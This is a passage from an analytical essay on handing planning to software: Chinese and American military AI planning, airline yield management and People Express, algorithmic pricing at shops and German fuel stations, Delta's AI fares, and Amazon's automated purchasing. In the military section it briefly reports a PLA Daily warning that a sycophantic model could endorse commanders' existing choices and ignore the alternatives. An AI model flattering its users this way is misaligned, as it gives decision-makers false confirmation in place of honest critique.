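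*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) covers a longer period, using keyword searches of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number of articles that explicitly reserved final authority over AI-enabled operations for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Total AI coverage rose from 967 articles to 2,513, so their share grew from a little under 5% to about 6%. The newspaper has repeated its position steadily and has not become much more cautious.

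That position preserves the human role of reviewer. In Lim's summary, machines may draft options, but the commander keeps the final decision and responsibility for it. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes a similar article that accepted AI in planning as long as it enhanced human decision-makers. Chinese doubts about machine command are therefore compatible with machine drafting, as is the Pentagon's assurance about Agent Network. An American officer would be wrong to read those doubts as a promise that Chinese staffs will keep writing their own plans.

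The South China Morning Post describes an article in China's *PLA Daily* that warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The article said a sycophantic model could endorse choices that commanders had already made and ignore the alternatives. This would also be a serious fault in a model that critiques human-drafted plans, so an army that keeps human drafters needs to test its machine critics for it, for instance by giving them plans from officers of different ranks that contain known errors.

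### Chinese claims about speed

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced that a system using the Chinese AI model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. This is the most widely repeated Chinese claim about planning speed, but Reuters, which found it while reviewing hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records, could not verify it.

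The claim is also about generating scenarios for military simulations rather than writing plans. *Military simulation major breakthrough!*, a May 2025 news report based on the university's own website, describes how this is done automatically. A scenario sets out the terrain, the forces and the starting conditions, and a staff then has to decide what to do in it. Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds is about one every five milliseconds, which suggests variations on a few settings rather than separately written situations. These would still be useful for testing a plan against many conditions, including a plan that a person has written. Scale AI's publicity similarly claims that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks.

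Other Chinese claims are no easier to check. According to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, the company DataExa advertises that a PLA command centre used its language model to cut the whole process, from assessing a threat to assessing the damage from an attack, to eight seconds. A missile can't fly far in that time, so the figure probably leaves out the attack itself or comes from a simulation. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a Chinese journal paper on an AI aide for battalion commanders that reportedly made decisions 43% faster.

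Researchers at China's National Defence University have gone further and built a "virtual commander". The South China Morning Post reports that it holds supreme command in large computer war games, where it learns from experience, but is confined to a laboratory. It both proposes and decides, though only in games. No real troops carry out its orders, so it fits the official line on human authority.

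### What each side knows about the other

Public American knowledge of Chinese planning comes mainly from newspapers, patents and tenders. The PLA controls what its authors may write in newspaper articles. Tenders show what the PLA wants to buy, but Reuters could not establish whether contractors had built all the products it found. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 contract notices for military AI from 2023 and 2024, which is good evidence about who sells to the PLA. None of these sources shows how Chinese staffs ordinarily draft plans or how good those plans are. Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry, find that secrecy makes the maturity of such systems hard to judge in any country.

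Stanley's testimony shows how heavily the American argument relies on indirect evidence. His main figure about China is an estimated $150–300 billion in state investment in energy and computing for AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal spending in the United States. He had already told the committee that American private spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion in 2025, which makes the comparison much less alarming. Computing power is also weak evidence of whether Chinese officers have stopped writing their own plans.

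Chinese observers have more official material to work with, because the Pentagon publishes its strategy, the names of its suppliers and some of its results. Fudan University analysts, for example, drew on a Pentagon press release to describe a persistent American emphasis on deployment speed. Chinese observers can know what American leaders intend, but they have to infer how well the software performs from phrases such as "days into seconds", which were meant partly to impress Congress, customers and adversaries.

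*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) argues that a lack of practical experience with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, makes it easy to overestimate an adversary's capability. Both authors work at China's National Defence University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their argument seems to apply to planning software too. If each side believes the other's publicity, both will speed up in response to systems that may not exist. Some Chinese writers also expect AI to favour whoever strikes first, according to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, which would make such a mistake more dangerous.

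### Rivals, budgets and vendors

The official reason for the push toward machine drafting is fear of a rival, which can be a sound reason even without proof that the rival is ahead. If machine drafting might prove decisive and an army would need years to catch up, it makes sense to prepare early. That justifies building and testing the tools, and perhaps training every staff to use them. It is a weaker reason to penalise exercises that leave the tools out, especially for a country that believes it is in the lead.

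China's push to plan faster may owe as much to domestic politics as to American software. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the most experienced officers on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to it in 2022 are now gone. In an argument Lim discusses, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of procurement requests, suggest that Chinese leaders may look to AI to make up for officers they do not fully trust. In that case, machine drafting would appeal to them even if no foreign army used it.

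Lim doubts that the substitution would work, because frightened officers send their superiors false reports. Software that plans from readiness and supply records would carry the errors into its plans, while systems that rely on satellites or radar would be affected much less. Human planners would read the same reports, but some would know which units tend to exaggerate.

Vendors in both countries gain from the race. Scale AI warns on its website that the window for securing an advantage is closing because adversaries such as China are organising around "command brains". It also sells one of the products that respond to this warning and is the source of the 36% figure that supports the product. Palantir's position became more secure in March 2026, when a Pentagon memo made Maven a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield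 Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported. Asia Times describes a white paper in which the Chinese vehicle software company Landship promotes DeepSeek for military planning and command.

The timing suggests that vendors were not the main cause of the policy. On 29 January, nearly three weeks after Hegseth signed the memorandum, The Washington Times (2026) covered Scale AI's report urging the Pentagon to adopt "agentic warfare". The company had held the Thunderforge contract since the previous March, so it could have influenced the policy earlier, but the public record doesn't show that it did. Vendors more clearly influence what the Pentagon believes about the software, since much of the evidence about its speed comes from them.

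Budgets best explain why a particular headquarters would give up human drafting. An American colonel cannot observe how quickly a Chinese staff plans, but can see a monthly ranking and a budget review. This is coercion from above in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, with foreign competition as the justification. Headquarters can also be pushed to use AI before it has shown results. In November, ten months after Hegseth tied exercise budgets to using AI, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early military uses of it had not lived up to the hype.

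Fear of China probably explains why the Pentagon's leaders want speed, while their own rules explain most of the pressure that staffs feel. Hegseth tied the metrics to cycle time, usage and impact, none of which depends on what Chinese planners do, so the rules would not relax by themselves if the fear turned out to be exaggerated. Even if American intelligence learned that PLA staffs still write every plan by hand, an exercise without AI would face the same budget review.

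## Pricing at airlines, fuel stations and online shops

Pricing is a good place to check what happens to organisations that plan more slowly than their rivals. A price list is a plan, because someone or something has to decide in advance what to charge for each seat, packet or litre. Airlines and shops can look up a rival's prices at any time, and they find out within weeks whether those prices are taking their customers. An American colonel, by contrast, cannot watch a Chinese military staff at work and may never have to fight it.

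### How many seats to sell cheaply

Holidaymakers tend to book flights early and want low fares, while business travellers book late and will pay much more. An airline that sells every seat cheaply to early bookers has none left for business travellers, but if it holds back too many seats, some fly empty. Deciding how many to hold back is the core of yield management, which the industry now usually calls revenue management.

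Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the discount fare is $100 and the full fare is $300. Plenty of people want the discount fare. The number who will later want the full fare is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40.

| Seats held back | Discount seats sold | Average full-fare passengers | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 17.5 | $13,250 |
| 30 | 70 | 22.5 | $13,750 |
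| 40 | 60 | 25 | $13,500 |

Holding back 30 seats is best. The general rule, which Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published in 1972, is to hold back one more seat as long as

(probability of selling it at full fare) × (full fare) > (discount fare)

Here the airline should hold back a seat only if the chance of selling it at full fare exceeds one third. That chance is a half for the 30th seat, so the airline should hold it back, but only a quarter for the 31st, which it should sell at the lower fare.

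Most of the gain in this example comes from charging two fares and holding some seats back. A manager who guessed 20 seats would earn $3,250 more than one who held none. Finding the exact number adds another $500, or about 4%. But an airline has to calculate that number for every flight and revise it as bookings come in, which is far too much arithmetic for people to do by hand across a large network.

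### What American's system computed

American Airlines began research on this problem in the early 1960s. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how the airline's analysts split it into three smaller problems. Overbooking means deciding how many tickets to sell beyond the number of seats, given that some passengers won't turn up. Discount allocation is the problem in the table. Traffic management deals with connecting flights, where the airline may prefer to keep a seat on a short flight for a passenger connecting to a long, expensive one. The system combined the three answers to set the number of seats on sale at each fare.

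Managers still set the fares and their conditions, and analysts still handled flights for which past bookings were a poor guide. Suppose an analyst knows that a trade fair is coming to town, so 40 people will certainly want the full fare on the flight in the table. The software relies only on the usual pattern and holds back 30 seats. If the analyst raises this to 40, the airline earns an extra $2,000, because ten seats sell for $300 instead of $100. If the trade fair turns out to be somewhere else, the override costs $250 on average. Such overrides therefore raise revenue on average if the analyst is right more than one time in nine.

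American estimated that yield management had brought in $1.4 billion over three years, roughly 1989 to 1991, and expected it to bring in more than $500 million a year after that. The company's figures cover the software and the analysts together, so they don't show how much the analysts' changes were worth. The three-year period also came several years after American's contest with People Express.

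### People Express

People Express began flying in 1981 with low costs and low fares. According to Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution*, it offered two fares a day on most routes, one peak and one off-peak. American launched its Ultimate Super Saver fares on 17 January 1985, according to edX's *Revenue Management*. Such discounts usually required passengers to book in advance and pay a penalty of as much as half the fare if they didn't show up. Few business travellers would accept those terms, so American could offer low prices to holidaymakers and still charge everyone else the full fare.

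Yield management was dangerous for a cheaper airline, as the same invented plane shows. Suppose a flight costs American $12,000 and People Express $9,000. If both sell all 100 seats for $100 each, American loses $2,000 and People Express makes a profit of $1,000. With yield management, American can match the $100 fare on 70 seats and still make $1,750. American then offers better service at the same fare, and People Express loses money if more than ten of its hundred passengers switch.

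Donald Burr, who ran People Express, blamed its collapse on these fares. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture quotes him as saying that the airline made money from 1981 until American's attack in 1985, and then "tipped right over into losing $50 million a month". Burr had reason to prefer this explanation, since the main alternative was that he had expanded the airline badly.

A good deal of evidence supports that alternative. Time reported that Burr had pushed into Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth, the home territory of Delta and American. In October 1985 he agreed to buy Frontier, a conventional airline in Denver that was already losing to Continental and United. Time reported that People Express removed Frontier's amenities, drove away its regular customers, and soon had to restore the amenities, while competitors cut their own fares. People Express had also borrowed heavily to grow, which made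 it harder to withstand a bad year. By November 1986 it was near bankruptcy and about to be sold, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

The two explanations overlap. The Christian Science Monitor, looking back in 1987, quoted an observer who asked why business travellers would choose People Express over United for roughly the same fare. Poor service was therefore a problem mainly once the older airlines could afford to match People Express's fares, and yield management did much to make that possible. But part of the older airlines' advantage was in selling rather than planning. Their reservation systems reached at least 20,000 travel agents, which let them offer many different discounts at once.

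If People Express had borrowed less and had not bought Frontier, it would probably have shrunk instead of collapsing. Southwest Airlines also sold a few simple fares, and it stayed profitable throughout these years. According to the edX course, 9 major carriers and more than 100 smaller ones went bankrupt between 1978 and 2002, so a single failure is weak evidence for any one cause. The lack of a yield management system was probably necessary for such a rapid collapse, but not sufficient.

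People Express also probably didn't lose because people drafted its plans. American's managers thought of offering cheap seats under strict conditions, and software worked out how many to sell on each flight. American's plan was therefore human-drafted too, by the definition that applies to a commander's sketch, and people and software divided the work as they did with CADET. People Express could have bought similar software and let its managers keep deciding what kinds of fares to offer. By the end of the 1990s, most of the world's large airlines had done roughly that.

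### Shops that reprice hourly and shops that reprice weekly

American Airlines took customers from a rival whose prices were simpler. But in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a study of online shops, Brown and MacKay (2019) found that a faster planner can also leave its rival better off.

Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They anonymised the shops as A to E. A and B could change prices within the hour. C changed them once a day, in the early morning. D and E changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

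The fast shops responded to price changes at the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%, and B did so about 0.3 more times, an increase of 34%. The fast shops also charged less. For identical products, B charged about 7% more than A, C about 10% more, D 28% more and E 33% more.

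Brown and MacKay's model explains why D and E might not have been in trouble despite their slow planning. A slow shop that fixes its price for a week knows that the fast shop will see the price and respond. If the slow shop charges more, the fast shop's most profitable response is to raise its own price too, while staying a little cheaper. The slow shop therefore loses fewer customers when it raises its price than it would if the fast shop's price stayed the same.

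In a simple example, two shops buy the same tablets for $10 a packet. When their prices are equal, each sells 40 packets a day. When one charges more, it loses ten customers to the other for every dollar of difference.

If both shops set prices on Sunday and leave them for the week, they settle at $14. Each earns $4 a packet on 40 packets, or $160 a day. Neither would gain by raising its price to $16 alone, since it would sell only 20 packets and earn $120.

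If one shop can reprice every hour and the slow shop charges $16, the fast shop earns most by charging $15. It sells 50 packets at a profit of $5 each and earns $250. Dropping to $14 would attract ten more customers but earn only $240. The slow shop sells 30 packets at a profit of $6 each and earns $180.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's daily profit | Fast shop's daily profit |
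|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reprice weekly | $14 | $14 | $160 | $160 |
| One reprices hourly | $16 | $15 | $180 | $250 |

Both shops gain at their customers' expense, although the fast shop would look very competitive to a shopper comparing the two websites. MacKay and Brown warned Britain's competition authority that a fast algorithm could lower the adopter's price relative to its rivals' and still raise every firm's price.

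The slow shop also has a reason to stay slow. If it bought the same technology, both shops could reprice every hour. In the model, they would then return to $14, and the slow shop would lose $20 a day. Brown and MacKay show that when firms can choose how often to reprice, they choose different speeds. This is almost the reverse of the competitive argument, in which one firm's automation forces the next firm to automate.

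The result for two equally fast shops holds only if each picks its best price at every update. If both instead commit in advance to rules that respond to each other's prices, prices can rise above $14 again, even if the owners make no agreement or threats. Such rules can also go badly wrong. Brown and MacKay mention a bookseller on Amazon whose software set a price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software charged 1.270589 times the bookseller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and a book about flies ended up at nearly $24 million. At that rate, a $100 book would reach that price in 52 rounds. Either rule might have looked reasonable to the person who wrote it, but anyone looking at the resulting price would have seen the problem at once.

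The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Brown and MacKay fitted a version of their model to the five shops and estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being right. With only five shops, it is also hard to know whether slow pricing causes high prices. D and E may have customers who are more loyal or care less about price. Brown and MacKay used differences between pack sizes to check whether delivery and distribution costs explained the gap, and found that they mostly didn't.

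The study is also about speed and doesn't directly address who drafts the prices. A shop that updates its prices just after midnight every Sunday is presumably using a program too. Even at the fastest shops, somebody has to write the rule that the software follows, and Brown and MacKay note that firms typically revise the rule less often than the software changes prices. A person can therefore draft a pricing strategy on Monday and let the software apply it every hour until Friday, much as a ship's officer can set priorities for missile defence in advance.

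### German fuel stations

The best evidence on what happens to a firm that doesn't automate when a rival does comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins changed, meaning the gap between what they charged for fuel and what they paid for it.

No public list showed which stations had adopted the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) had to infer it. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, they explain that they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station priced. For example, a station might start changing its prices much more often, in smaller steps, and respond faster to the station across the road. Most of the breaks they found came at around the time the software spread, which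 suggests that the method works reasonably well. It could still misclassify a station that had only changed managers, or miss one that adopted the software but barely changed its pricing.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions made at the brand's headquarters. If a brand adopts the software across many towns, its station in any one town becomes more likely to use it, for reasons that have little to do with that town. They could then compare stations whose headquarters had pushed the software more or less strongly.

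In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors, and found no rise at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, average margins didn't change if only one adopted pricing software, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

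The software had no effect at stations without competitors. If the gain came from predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. It seems to come instead from how two programs respond to each other. They may have learned to avoid undercutting, or their fast responses may make undercutting pointless, since a station that cuts its price wins few extra customers if its neighbour matches the cut within minutes.

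This is mostly reassuring for stations that kept pricing the old way next to an automated rival, because margins in their markets didn't fall. But that finding is an average for the two stations, so one station's margin could have risen while the other's fell. Margins also don't show how many litres each station sold, so some hold-outs may still have lost business.

Fuel stations have a different incentive to automate than militaries do. A station whose rival already uses pricing software doesn't need it to avoid losing to that rival, but has a good deal to gain by buying it, because both stations' margins rise once both have adopted. If the station declines, it gives up that gain and local drivers benefit. So when slower planners disappear from a market, regulators can't assume that the faster ones served customers better.

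Brown and MacKay's model predicts that if only one of two firms can change its prices quickly, both firms' prices will rise, but the German study found no such effect. One possible reason is that fuel stations were already changing their prices several times a day by older methods, so software at one station created a much smaller difference in speed than the one between a shop that changes prices hourly and one that changes them weekly.

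### AI fares at Delta and other airlines

Airlines are now replacing parts of the yield management they built after the 1980s. Constantin (2026), in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, reports that analysts have long relied on rules of thumb such as raising fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full. Such a rule works much the same way whether the flight reaches that point six months or a week before departure. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and other airlines are adopting software that uses dozens of variables to adjust fares continuously. Constantin expects fares to rise on busy routes, where the old rules left bargains, and perhaps to fall on quiet ones.

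Delta has been the most open about its plans. According to AirlineGeeks' *Senators Press Delta For Details On AI-Guided Ticket Pricing*, Delta used software from the company Fetcherr to price about 1% of its network in November 2024 and 3% of domestic flights in July 2025, and aimed for 20% by the end of 2025. Even at 20%, most flights would have used the older combination of software and analysts.

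Airlines traditionally have one group of people set a grid of fares and another decide which of them to keep on sale. According to Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, Delta told investors in 2024 that it wanted to merge the two jobs, so that software would generate one price in response to each search. Delta's president at the time compared the software to a "super analyst" that works continuously. The software would then create the offer itself, instead of working out the numbers for fares that people had designed.

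In a July 2025 letter to three senators, Delta (2025) described the software more modestly, as a decision-support tool whose recommendations analysts "oversee and fine-tune". In that arrangement, the software proposes fares and the analysts review them. They can't be reviewing many fares individually, because Delta mentions tens of millions of fares in the same letter. If the software proposed a fifth of 20 million fares and an analyst spent ten seconds on each, a single pass would take about 11,000 hours, and Delta files fares several times a day. The analysts must be checking samples, exceptions or general settings. That may be enough for most fares, since a bad price on one flight, unlike a bad battle plan, does little harm and can be corrected within hours.

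The gains remain uncertain. In 2026 Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, suggested that AI could raise the company's profit margin from 10% to 15%, which would increase profits by half, or about $3 billion by Leff's estimate. But Bastian hoped to achieve this over several years, mostly through savings on costs such as crews, fuel and maintenance. He put the cost savings at two to four percentage points, which would raise the margin only to between 12% and 14%. The rest would have to come from revenue, and he gave no separate figure for fares.

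Leff doubts that AI will let airlines overcharge desperate travellers, because a rival could profitably offer them a lower fare. Competition normally works this way, but the fuel station case suggests a limit. An airline has little reason to undercut a rival if it expects the rival's software to match the new fare before many people have booked. Leff's argument is stronger on routes with many airlines than on routes with two, and where at least one airline is slow to respond.

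### The political response

Most of the political objections concern surveillance pricing, the use of buyers' personal information to set the prices they see. The three U.S. senators who wrote to Delta in July 2025 feared that fares would rise to each customer's "pain point". Delta replied that it had never used personal data to set individual prices and had no plans to. In a November 2025 letter, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) contrasted that denial with an earlier statement by Delta's president that the software would tailor fares "to you, the individual". Leff accepts that the denial is true of Delta's present practice but calls it misleading because it doesn't match what Delta told investors about its future pricing.

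In June 2026, the head of the trade group Airlines for America told a House hearing that the group would support a ban on surveillance pricing (Maharishi, 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to explain how they use personal data in pricing or pay. It had proposed in August to require firms to disclose personalised prices, and legislators in at least 30 states had considered bills on pricing that year (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*). Delta and JetBlue again denied using personal data to set individual fares.

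Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* explains that the orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Companies have 45 days to answer, so the first replies are due around mid-December. The FTC may be unable to do much about airlines whatever it learns. Leff notes that the law leaves the policing of unfair airline practices to the Department of Transportation, and argues that federal law overrides state rules on fares.

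None of these proposals would keep people drafting prices. An airline could obey a complete ban on surveillance pricing and still let software set every fare from total demand, competitors' prices and the number of seats left. This is probably why the industry finds a ban easy to support. A ban would also apply to an analyst who set individual fares by hand from customers' purchase records.

### When slow planning was fatal, costly or harmless

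Slow planning came closest to putting a company out of business at People Express, because American's faster planning let it take customers at a profit. American's cheap seats brought in money it would otherwise have missed, so it gave up little by offering them. In an ordinary price war, the attacker's profit falls too, as the two allergy shops show. If the fast shop dropped its price to $12 to hurt the slow one, the slow shop's best reply would be to charge $13, and its daily profit would fall from $180 to $90. But the fast shop's own profit would fall from $250 to $100, and few owners would give up $150 a day for long to take $90 from a rival's profit.

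The slow shop's survival would depend on its other bills. If its rent were $50 a day, it would still make a profit of $40. At $100 a day it would lose money, and a bank loan would make it fail sooner. Similarly, People Express probably could have survived its costly disadvantage if it had not also had debt and bought Frontier.

Being slow can be harmless when the faster firm mostly follows its rivals' prices. The weekly shop in the example even earned more because its rival was fast. The last fuel station to hold out can stay in business, but it gives up the higher margin it would earn by joining its rival. Airlines that are slow to adopt AI fares may be in a similar position, though it is too early to know. They already have yield management, so they are not nearly as far behind Delta as People Express was behind American.

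A slow firm can't count on these conditions lasting. The shop that updates its prices weekly is safe only while its rival's software is set to maximize immediate profit. If the rival's owners wanted a larger market share instead, they could change one setting, and the slower shop wouldn't find out until its next update.

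## Amazon's transfer of purchasing plans from managers to software

Between about 2012 and 2018, Amazon moved most of its purchase planning from people to software. A retailer can check a rival's prices within minutes, but it can't see how much stock the rival has ordered for next month. Ordering badly still loses a retailer money through empty shelves and clearance sales, even if no competitor notices. Purchasing is therefore a useful case for distinguishing competitive pressure from the wish to save money.

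Most of what outsiders know about this change comes from two journalistic accounts. The first, a June 2018 Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, relied largely on unnamed current and former employees. The second, TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, is an extract from a book for which Alex Kantrowitz interviewed some of the people involved.

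### From buyers to "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's buyers were called vendor managers. One who dealt with Tide, for example, worked out how much detergent each warehouse should hold, when it should arrive and what Amazon would pay per unit, then negotiated the price and placed the order. Vendor managers also agreed the terms of "lightning deals", the short sales that Amazon runs around holidays.

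In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to plan its purchases. The effort to automate the work became known as Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, led it with a team that varied from a few dozen scientists to more than 100. Amazon had about 20 million products. Textbook methods could forecast demand for those that sold in large numbers, but failed for those that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by using it to simulate the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of human buyers.

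Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them by region in the vendor managers' ordering tools, but managers still wrote the orders. In 2015 Amazon renamed the project Hands off the Wheel, and the software's order became the default. Senior leaders set high targets for the share of actions to be taken without human involvement.

At first, managers could easily override the software. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could raise the order to meet demand the software hadn't forecast. Later, the Los Angeles Times reports, managers had to justify overrides, and the push to automate made them reluctant to try. Some changes needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive who ran a whole product area. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that she used to spend much of her time before big holidays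 thinking about what to order, and that management gradually took this work away. In about 2016, the software also took over lightning deals. A handbag maker, for example, now entered its offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many bags it would buy.

Amazon had therefore already tried having people draft orders with help from software, and it gave that up. Nobody has published a comparison of that arrangement with software alone. Herbrich's simulations compared software with the buyers' past results, not with buyers who could see its forecasts.

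### What happened to the managers

Herbrich described the new job as a move "from typing to selecting". Managers who used to decide how many units to buy now looked for the reason when the software got a number wrong. In one case the system was failing to forecast some basic clothes. Herbrich could not believe that white socks were hard to predict, and ordered a review of the data. The review found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, because of misspellings and non-standard names. The forecasts recovered after the team standardised the colours. This corrected every product with the same fault, while an override would have corrected only one order for socks. Finding the fault depended on someone knowing that demand for socks should be easy to predict.

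In a 2020 statement on its website, Amazon said it had moved purchasing plans to software so that it could reassign people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. The statement summarises an article by Kantrowitz, so it isn't independent of the other sources. Jeff Wilke, who used to run Amazon's consumer business, also told Kantrowitz that people were moving from repetitive tasks to invention.

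The former employees mostly agree that the software was good at buying. Kwon called it "a better model", and Neil Ackerman, a former general manager, said that human buyers usually bought the wrong amount. Employees received part of their pay in Amazon shares, which may have made them more sympathetic. One former vendor manager, whom Kantrowitz calls Tim, said he asked at a meeting whether the staff were working themselves out of a job, and the presenter more or less agreed. Tim later knew of product categories that had gone from 12 people to 3 in two years.

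Kantrowitz (2022), in *What Happened To Amazon's Employees After AI Automated Their Work*, reports that Amazon gave many of the displaced managers new roles instead of firing them. They stayed at the company but no longer proposed purchasing plans. Most of Tim's former colleagues had become product or program managers, who develop new products and projects. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* (2026) lists later, harsher cuts at Amazon of up to 30,000 corporate jobs, about a tenth of its corporate staff, but gives no figure for purchasing.

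### Rivals, cost and the marketplace

Amazon doesn't seem to have been copying a competitor. Walmart and Target were spending heavily to catch up with it, according to the Bloomberg report. None of the people interviewed described a rival whose better ordering forced Amazon to respond. Competition still mattered indirectly, since higher costs would have raised Amazon's prices and customers could have gone elsewhere.

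Cost is a stronger explanation. Herbrich said that a vendor manager had once handled a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only examples, but they show the scale of the problem. To cover 20 million products, Amazon would need 40,000 vendor managers if each handled 500 products, but only 400 if each handled 50,000. A shop that sells 400 products doesn't have this problem and could keep its human buyer for years after Amazon had dropped its own.

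The third influence was Amazon's marketplace, where other companies sell through its website. In 2015 marketplace sales passed those of Amazon's own retail team. A person familiar with the finances told Bloomberg that the marketplace had an operating margin of 10%, against 5% for the retail team. At annual sales meetings, a team of 15 running a retail category would hear that one person from the marketplace side had achieved faster growth. The marketplace may help explain why Amazon moved in 2015 from offering forecasts to discouraging managers from overriding them, but it can't have prompted Project Yoda, which began three years earlier.

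Sellers on Amazon's marketplace decide how much to stock and what to charge. Some use software for this, and others presumably don't. As sales moved to the marketplace, part of the planning passed from Amazon's managers to these sellers, so the loss of vendor managers overstates how much human drafting disappeared.

The pressure on individual managers came from above, as it does for American headquarters under the Pentagon's rules on AI use. Under a target for the share of hands-off actions, every override counted as a failure, even one that would have made money. Whether the policy was good depends on how many overrides make money, which researchers have measured at other companies.

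### Merchants who overruled the software

Software at an American car-parts retailer flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, who are its head-office buyers, rejected the advice more than half the time and kept the products. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the merchants were right to do so.

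For each flagged product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. Everything else about the product was the same, so any lasting difference in profit came from the overrides. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, but the main analysis used only the 4,400 or so that the software flagged in at least 30 stores.

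The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average. But for parts that were new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall result was negative because most parts were mature or in decline.

The likely reason is that merchants had information about new parts that the software lacked. A new part has no sales history. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy parts straight from manufacturers such as Bosch, so independent shops see little of the early demand. Merchants can learn about it from the manufacturers, whom they talk to all the time. For a ten-year-old brake pad, the sales history already contains most of what a supplier could tell a merchant.

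Kesavan and Kushwaha's result strongly supports limiting overrides but does little to justify forbidding them. A retailer could let merchants decide about new parts and leave the rest to the software. The trial also covered only decisions to keep or remove a product, and the merchants responded to the software's proposal instead of writing a plan first.

### Changing the forecast instead of the order

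*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later trial at a spare parts chain, where merchants could intervene in a different way. For some products, the software forecast demand and set the stock with no human involvement. For others, merchants could change the forecast, and the software then calculated the stock from the new number. The trial involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products.

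This time the human changes raised profit by an average of 4.92%. The two trials differ in several ways, so it isn't certain that the method of intervening explains the different results, but there is a good reason why it might. A merchant who changes the forecast only has to estimate demand, because the software then accounts for shelf space and storage costs, while a merchant who vetoes a removal has to weigh all of these at once.

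Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when such changes make a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let η be the amount the merchant adds. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The middle term is always positive, because people's changes are partly guesswork and add scatter of their own. The last term is negative if merchants tend to push the forecast up when it is too low and down when it is too high. The change therefore helps only if

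cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

A merchant with accurate information can still make the forecast worse by over-reacting to it. In the trial, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 to the variance and their knowledge removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

The 30% of products with the highest gross margin (last year's sales times the profit on each unit) accounted for the whole net benefit of the merchants' forecast changes. For the other products, changes mostly made no difference, and for some low-margin products they reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecast for around 80% of established products, whether the margin was high or low. The chain could have kept all of the gain and spared merchants most of the work by limiting changes to the top 30%, which it could easily have identified in advance from last year's margins.

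This arrangement weakens one of the main reasons for keeping human drafters. Fama and Jensen held that people far down a hierarchy often propose decisions because their knowledge is hard to pass on. The merchants could pass on what they knew about a new part fairly easily by correcting a number, and the software still wrote the order. Similarly, a grocery manager who knows about the school fair could raise Saturday's forecast for soft drinks without writing the order. Knowledge that doesn't fit into a forecast, such as an idea for a new kind of promotion, would be harder to supply this way.

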